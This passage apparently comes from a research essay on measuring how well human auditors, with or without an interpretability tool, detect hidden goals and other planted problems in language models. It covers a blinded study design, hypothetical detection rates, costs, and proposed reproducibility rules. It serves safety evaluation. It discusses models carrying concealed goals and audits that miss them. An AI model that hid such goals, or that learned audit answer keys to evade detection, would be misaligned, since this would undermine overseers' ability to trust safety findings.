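2. They recruit 18 people like those who will use the tool in real audits. Nobody who prepared the models takes part, and the readers do not know how many models have a problem.
3. Three different readers examine each model. One has the usual documents and tests but no interpretability tool, one also has the tool, and one has placebo explanations in place of the tool's output.
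4. Each reader clears the model, names a problem or answers "inconclusive". A flawed model counts as found only if the reader names the planted problem.
5. Before the first audit, the researchers publish the main measure, the treatment of inconclusive answers, and the detection rate that would justify relying on a null finding.

Each reader does ten audits, for a total of 180, and never sees the same model twice. For an NLA, a placebo could be real explanations taken from similar transcripts of a different, sound model. If readers do as well with the placebo as with the tool, the benefit came from something else, such as spending longer on the transcripts.

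Suppose the results are these.

| Condition | Flawed models found | Sound models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 15 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Placebo explanations | 16 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Interpretability tool | 24 of 30 | 3 of 30 |

With the tool, readers found 24 of the 30 flawed models, or 80%, with a 95% interval of roughly 61% to 92%. If the true rate were below 61%, readers would find 24 or more in fewer than one study in 40, and if it were above 92%, they would find 24 or fewer in fewer than one in 40. The detection rate was 30 percentage points higher than without the tool, but with groups this small the true difference could plausibly be anything from about 7 to 53 points. Testing twice as many flawed models, with the same success rate, would narrow the detection interval to about 68% to 89%.

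For the developer that began with a 5% chance of a hidden goal, a null finding would now lower that chance to about 1.2%. Uncertainty about detection alone gives a range of about 0.5% to 2.2%. A committee that accepts at most 1% would still need other evidence. These figures assume that the audits are independent, and they would be less certain if two or three weak readers had made most of the errors.

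### Cost, speed and realism

If each audit takes a day and a specialist costs $1,500 a day, the readers would cost $270,000, before the cost of training the models and preparing the documents. That is a lot for a university laboratory, but less than METR spent on AI readers in one investigation. A developer that cannot justify the expense should reconsider how much to rely on the finding.

Speed is a harder problem because AI companies release models every few months, and Barez and colleagues advise regulators to re-evaluate earlier analyses when developers fine-tune the target model. A developer could run the full study when it introduces a new tool, then test each new model with a smaller set of planted problems. The smaller test could reveal a large fall in detection but would be too imprecise to measure a small one. Testers could also start with an early version of the new model while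 training continues, as long as they later check that the tool still works on the final version.

Few people can do this work, and a company may have only six researchers who read NLA output. Testing those six would require 30 audits from each, or about six working weeks, but the study would then measure the actual readers rather than a sample. Outside institutes could lend auditors or prepare the models, which would keep the company's staff blinded. The company can test the design on AI readers first, so that people don't waste time auditing models that are too easy or broken.

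Planted problems may be easier to find than real ones, as the comparison of training methods by Szablewski and colleagues suggests. Readers who find only 40% of planted problems are therefore unlikely to find most of the real ones, but readers who find 80% could still have a much lower rate for real problems. Researchers should report results separately for each training method. They could also include real problems from earlier models, although these may be easier to find than the problems nobody has found.

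The supposedly sound models could also contain real problems that nobody planted, because Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove odd behaviours that their base model already had. The study plan should say who will check auditors' reports of such problems, and how to score them, before anyone knows which tool produced them.

### Reproducibility rules and pilot audits

Two proposals could make such studies more common. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a leading machine learning conference require papers to list every safety claim they make, with each claim's scope and the materials needed to check it. The proposed rules have three levels of disclosure.

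| Disclosure | When it applies | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Release of the materials creates no serious risk | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
| Controlled | Publication is risky, but reviewers can examine the materials in private | Strong but qualified conclusions |
| Restricted | Even private review is impossible | Context only, not a claim that a model is safe to release |

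The last row would be useful well beyond conferences. A developer that cannot let anyone examine the activations behind a null finding could still mention the finding, but could not base a release decision on it. Reviewers would check whether the chosen level was justified, which would make the rules harder to evade.

The proposal covers conference papers, but developers report many of their findings in system cards, which no conference reviews. Reproducing an analysis also doesn't show that its output was interpreted correctly, because a second team could rerun an NLA on the same transcripts, get the same paragraphs and misread them in the same way. The inventory should also state who read the output and how often such readers are right in cases where the correct reading is known.

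*Interpretability as Alignment* proposes pilot interpretability audits on medium-sized open models. It warns that auditors could gain false confidence from "explanation theater", meaning compelling accounts that fail under scrutiny. Its suggested measures for such work include audit coverage, causal fidelity and certification efficiency, but not how often auditors reach the right conclusion.

A pilot would be a good place to add that measure. Researchers can plant problems in open models without a developer's permission, and other teams can repeat the study. The organisers should not publish all the answers at once, though, because future auditors would learn them and future AI readers might train on them. They could release half of the 60 models with a full account of what was wrong in each, and keep the other half for the next group of readers.
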